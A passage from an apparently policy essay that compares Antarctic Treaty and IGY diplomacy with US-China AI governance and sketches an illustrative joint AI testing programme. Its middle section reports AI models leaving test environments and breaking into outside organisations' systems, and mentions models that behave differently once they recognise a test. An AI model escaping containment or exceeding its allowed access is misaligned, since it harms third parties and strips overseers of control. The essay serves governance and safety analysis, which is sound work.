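| Speed of change | Slow | Important changes within months | Much less favourable |
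| Shared danger | A costly quarrel over claims, and possible nuclear fallout | AI models that break into outside systems | Possibly more favourable |

The most important difference between Antarctica and AI is probably their value. An Antarctic station was very unlikely to change the balance of power, but officials in Washington think a lead in AI could. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up.

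China is about as hard to leave out of an agreement as the Soviet Union was in 1958. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. The United States could not have removed the Soviet bases without force, but it can still slow China by restricting its chip supply. An American official who expects those restrictions to restore a wide lead has a reason to wait instead of negotiating.

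Washington and Beijing also have no deadline for a decision. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments in September 2026, discussed in Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), but neither the proposal nor the commitments set a deadline for the two governments. A disaster might force them to decide, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, notes that countries do not agree about AI's risks as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

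Visibility is a more mixed case. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see much of each other's largest projects now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. An inspector in a data centre could count the chips and measure the electricity, but would need software access or company records to learn what the chips were doing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This may be possible, but engineers have not yet finished building the tools for it.

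Governments in the IGY could tell their expeditions what data to share. In AI, private companies hold much of the most important data, as *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out. Even a legal duty to report may not get companies to disclose it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, possibly because the European rules were unclear.

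The US government would therefore have to bind its companies by law before it could promise much to China. Such a law could fail for lack of support at home. According to *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases ran into trouble in the United States because Americans had not first agreed among themselves on climate action.

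The pace of AI also makes the IGY's methods harder to copy. Scientists could spend years analysing IGY readings because the ice and the earth's magnetic field changed slowly. Pouget and colleagues note that the UN's climate panel, often a model for proposed AI bodies, typically takes five to seven years to produce a report. An AI assessment on that schedule would describe models that few people still used. Governments can be slow to act in Antarctica too. The rules they adopted in 2005 on liability for environmental damage there have still not taken effect, according to *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026).

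### A danger to both countries

AI may offer a better starting point than Antarctica in one respect, because it could harm both rivals at home without either intending it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had left a test environment and broken into the working systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, and urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. The search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts in August, while collecting material to share with METR, the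 outside reviewer. This is a modest argument for sharing, because preparing evidence for someone else exposed a gap in the company's own search.

Meta confirmed a similar break-in in early August. In separate tests of seven models, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and they found no evidence of real-world harm. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure counts incidents under investigation, so it does not show how many models had broken out.

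It is less clear that China regards this as its own problem. Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), which describes the British tests, asked in its headline why "U.S. AI models" kept breaking out. It also reported suspicions of commercial hype and quoted a computer scientist at Imperial College London who said OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model doubled as an advertisement. A Chinese official who accepted this account might conclude that American companies should fix their tests and that China doesn't need to do anything.

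The danger is probably shared anyway, because a model that escapes from a test can enter a system in any country, as an OpenAI model did when it got into an Australian government website. Chinese companies are building similar agents and could make similar mistakes when they test them. The title of Yang (2026), *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, draws the relevant distinction. A country can decide where to aim a missile, but a pathogen that leaks from a laboratory may well infect people nearby first. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation is not.

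A shared danger does not automatically lead to restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. A simple model helps to show what would have to be true. Suppose that a race between the two is worth 0 to a government. Restraint by both is worth *r*, racing while the rival holds back is worth *t*, and holding back while the rival secretly races costs *d*. If the government thinks that its rival will comply with probability *p*, it should prefer restraint when:

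*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d* > *pt*, or *p* > *d* / (*d* + *r* − *t*)

With *r* = 3, *t* = 1 and *d* = 4, the government needs to be more than 67 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to reduce *d* to 1, that threshold would fall to 33 per cent. But if winning the race is worth more than mutual restraint, so that *t* is larger than *r*, no level of confidence is enough to justify restraint.

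Safety research could therefore help in two ways. Better verification would reduce the harm from being cheated and might make cheating less likely. Evidence that nobody can reliably control a very powerful model would reduce the value of winning the race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, focuses on the first and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. The second may matter more in Washington, where Trump and his officials describe the race as worth winning.

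### What would the two countries freeze?

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty gave governments less reason to build stations, because a new station could no longer support a territorial claim. The United States and China could not end their AI competition with a similar clause, because a more powerful model is useful to its developer even if it cannot support a legal claim. They would have to limit AI development itself, or protect each other's positions on related disputes while they cooperated.

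*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed safely. Most proposals for AI treaties would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, which governments can measure more easily than what a model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Experts are far from agreeing on a number, since the highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest.

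Any limit on training computation would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Suppose they could cut the amount needed to a third every year. In the nearly nineteen months the Antarctic Treaty took to enter into force, developers working within a fixed limit would become able to train models that had needed more than five times as much computation when the treaty was signed. Some of the proposals would have governments review the limit every year, and others every few months. Article IV has never needed such a review, because territorial claims do not grow more powerful while they are frozen.

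The two countries would also have to decide what to do about the American lead. If both stopped where they were, China would stay behind, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If both accepted the same ceiling, China could keep advancing until it reached the American level, which Trump objects to. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to mutual limits. The Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty without such a threat, and China could respond with trade restrictions of its own.

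**A limit on certain uses** would resemble the treaty's bans on military activity and nuclear explosions. The two countries have already said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they could also agree to ban other uses of AI that neither wants. Such a ban can require them to give up little, but outsiders would find many violations almost impossible to detect.

A rule about how laboratories test their models might be easier to check. For example, the two governments could agree that no laboratory would test a model's hacking ability on a system connected to the live internet. This would address the cause of several of the 2026 incidents, and inspectors could examine a test network without learning how a company had trained its model. However, tests on a closed copy of the internet would be less realistic, and the British testers connected their models to the live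 internet on purpose to find out what the models could do. An exception for government testers would make inspection harder, as the Soviet delegation said in 1959 of exceptions to the nuclear ban.

**A without-prejudice clause** is the closest match to the gentlemen's agreement. The two governments would state that neither conceded anything on chip controls, regulation or the role of the United Nations by taking part in joint research. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, has argued that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws or aligned regulations, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank. If he is right, leaving those disagreements unresolved would limit the research very little.

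A useful clause would also have to cover the results, as the gentlemen's agreement did. For AI, governments would have to promise not to use results from a joint test to justify new sanctions or export controls. The United States would find this difficult, because the department that runs its testing centre also runs its controls on chips, and members of Congress would want to act if a joint test showed that a Chinese model was dangerous. Without the promise, though, Chinese laboratories would have a strong reason to submit only models they expected to do well.

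The clause would let research begin, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building anything. The gentlemen's agreement had the same limitation, and governments needed a treaty to go further. The two countries would most plausibly negotiate a rule on testing next. A limit on training would be the hardest to agree on because it is much closer to what worries people about AI.

### An illustration: a one-year programme

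The programme below is an illustration of how the IGY's methods might carry over. Neither government has proposed it.

| Feature | IGY | Illustrative AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Members | National committees of scientists | Public testing institutes and universities in the United States, China and about six other countries |
| Organiser | CSAGI, with a Belgian secretary general | A committee that chooses members by subject, with an office in Singapore |
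| Subject | The earth, the oceans and the upper atmosphere | How to keep AI agents inside a test, and how to tell when a model has recognised one |
| Data | Standard readings, with copies at several World Data Centres | Results of the same tests on the same open-weight models, with a full archive in each country |
| Exchanged staff | One scientist each way in Antarctica each winter | Four researchers each way, for six months at public institutes |
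| Legal terms | The gentlemen's agreement | A without-prejudice clause and a temporary ban on hacking tests connected to the live internet |
| Length | 18 months | 12 months, with results every three months |
| Decision | Unplanned; governments began treaty talks during the programme | Whether to make the temporary ban binding, with a right to inspect |

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested similar subjects in October 2026. He told a Brookings audience that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without immediately requiring binding limits on both sides. His examples included testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build a closed environment that would actually contain a model. Solving the containment problem would help American and Chinese laboratories equally.

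China would need an equal say in the tests. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a leading Beijing university, says that the Chinese government has not published a clear agenda for the AI talks and that, as a result, many of the proposed topics come from the United States. The committee could ask each country to design half of the tests. It should also settle who may join before it announces anything, because Beijing left the IGY over Taiwan. Admitting institutions instead of countries would help, but might not be enough if a Taiwanese university applied.

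The archives could avoid a weakness of the World Data Centres, where scientists often could not tell why data were missing. Each institute in the AI programme would mark every missing result as late, not attempted or withheld. An institute could lie, but researchers on exchange there would have some chance of noticing, and the other side could learn which subjects were sensitive from the results honestly marked "withheld".

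An end date alone would probably not force a decision. The end of the IGY worried governments because the Soviet stations would outlast it. If a joint AI programme ended, neither country would be worse off than before. The temporary ban on connected hacking tests would give them a reason to decide, because once it lapsed, each country's laboratories could resume the tests and the other country would again have to worry about an escaped model. Officials would have a year's experience of the rule and a date by which to replace it.

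The ban would have to cover companies, because the models that escaped belonged to them. The two governments might need new laws or contracts before the programme could start. Inspectors could visit only the test sites that a country declared, so a laboratory could run a secret test elsewhere. The programme would give each side evidence of how willingly the other complied at declared sites, much as the IGY gave countries evidence of how willingly others set aside their territorial claims.

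A permanent institute would be an alternative. The Vienna institute, IIASA, has lasted since 1972, and during the Cold War it housed the only direct computer link between Moscow and Washington, according to its *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026). IIASA says its value lies in what became possible because a line of conversation stayed open, which is reasonable but hard to test. An institute can keep rivals talking through bad years, but it gives them no deadline for reaching an agreement. IIASA also took six years to set up, and AI will change a great deal in that time.

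### Objections to starting with science

People who want binding limits soon may see any research programme as a delay. A year is a long time in AI, and a government that dislikes limits can always ask for more evidence. The test-ban talks support this worry, because governments kept testing underground after seismologists had met the detection standard the United States once demanded.

The reply is that some limits cannot work until the research is done. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control did not yet suit AI, partly because negotiators lacked the data they needed. Barnett and Scher want an eventual halt to frontier AI development, but they also propose about 400 research questions, many about how to make a halt possible. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety also called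 for joint work on verification, which they said could let states commit to specific agreements.

This is a good reason to do verification research but a weak reason to finish it before negotiating. In Antarctica, the science and the diplomacy mostly happened at the same time. AI negotiators could likewise agree on rules that need little new science, such as the ban on connected hacking tests, while researchers worked on the science needed for harder rules.

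Critics could also say that joint research would make a dangerous race look responsible. A company or government could point to its safety programme when asked to slow down. The IGY offers some evidence for this, since governments used science as cover in Antarctica and the satellite programme helped to start a space race. But the same cover allowed the Soviet Union and the United States to work on a continent where neither recognised the other's rights. Cover is most harmful when a programme's members don't have to change anything. Without the temporary ban, the illustrative programme would be open to this criticism, because every laboratory could take part and carry on as before.

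The remaining worry is that shared research would help the other side build more powerful models. The programme would limit this risk by using models whose weights are already public and by keeping visitors out of companies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that talks could focus on systems for governing AI models and avoid core technical details. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* also favours starting with governance research.

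RAND adds a reason to begin contact before an emergency. Earlier contact between the United States and the Soviet Union was an important reason that American help with locks for Soviet nuclear weapons succeeded. A lack of earlier contact hindered similar help for China and Pakistan when it would have made sense.

None of these precautions would remove the risk entirely. A researcher who spends six months at a foreign institute learns which problems its staff find difficult and which they have stopped asking about, and will take that knowledge home whatever agreement is in place.
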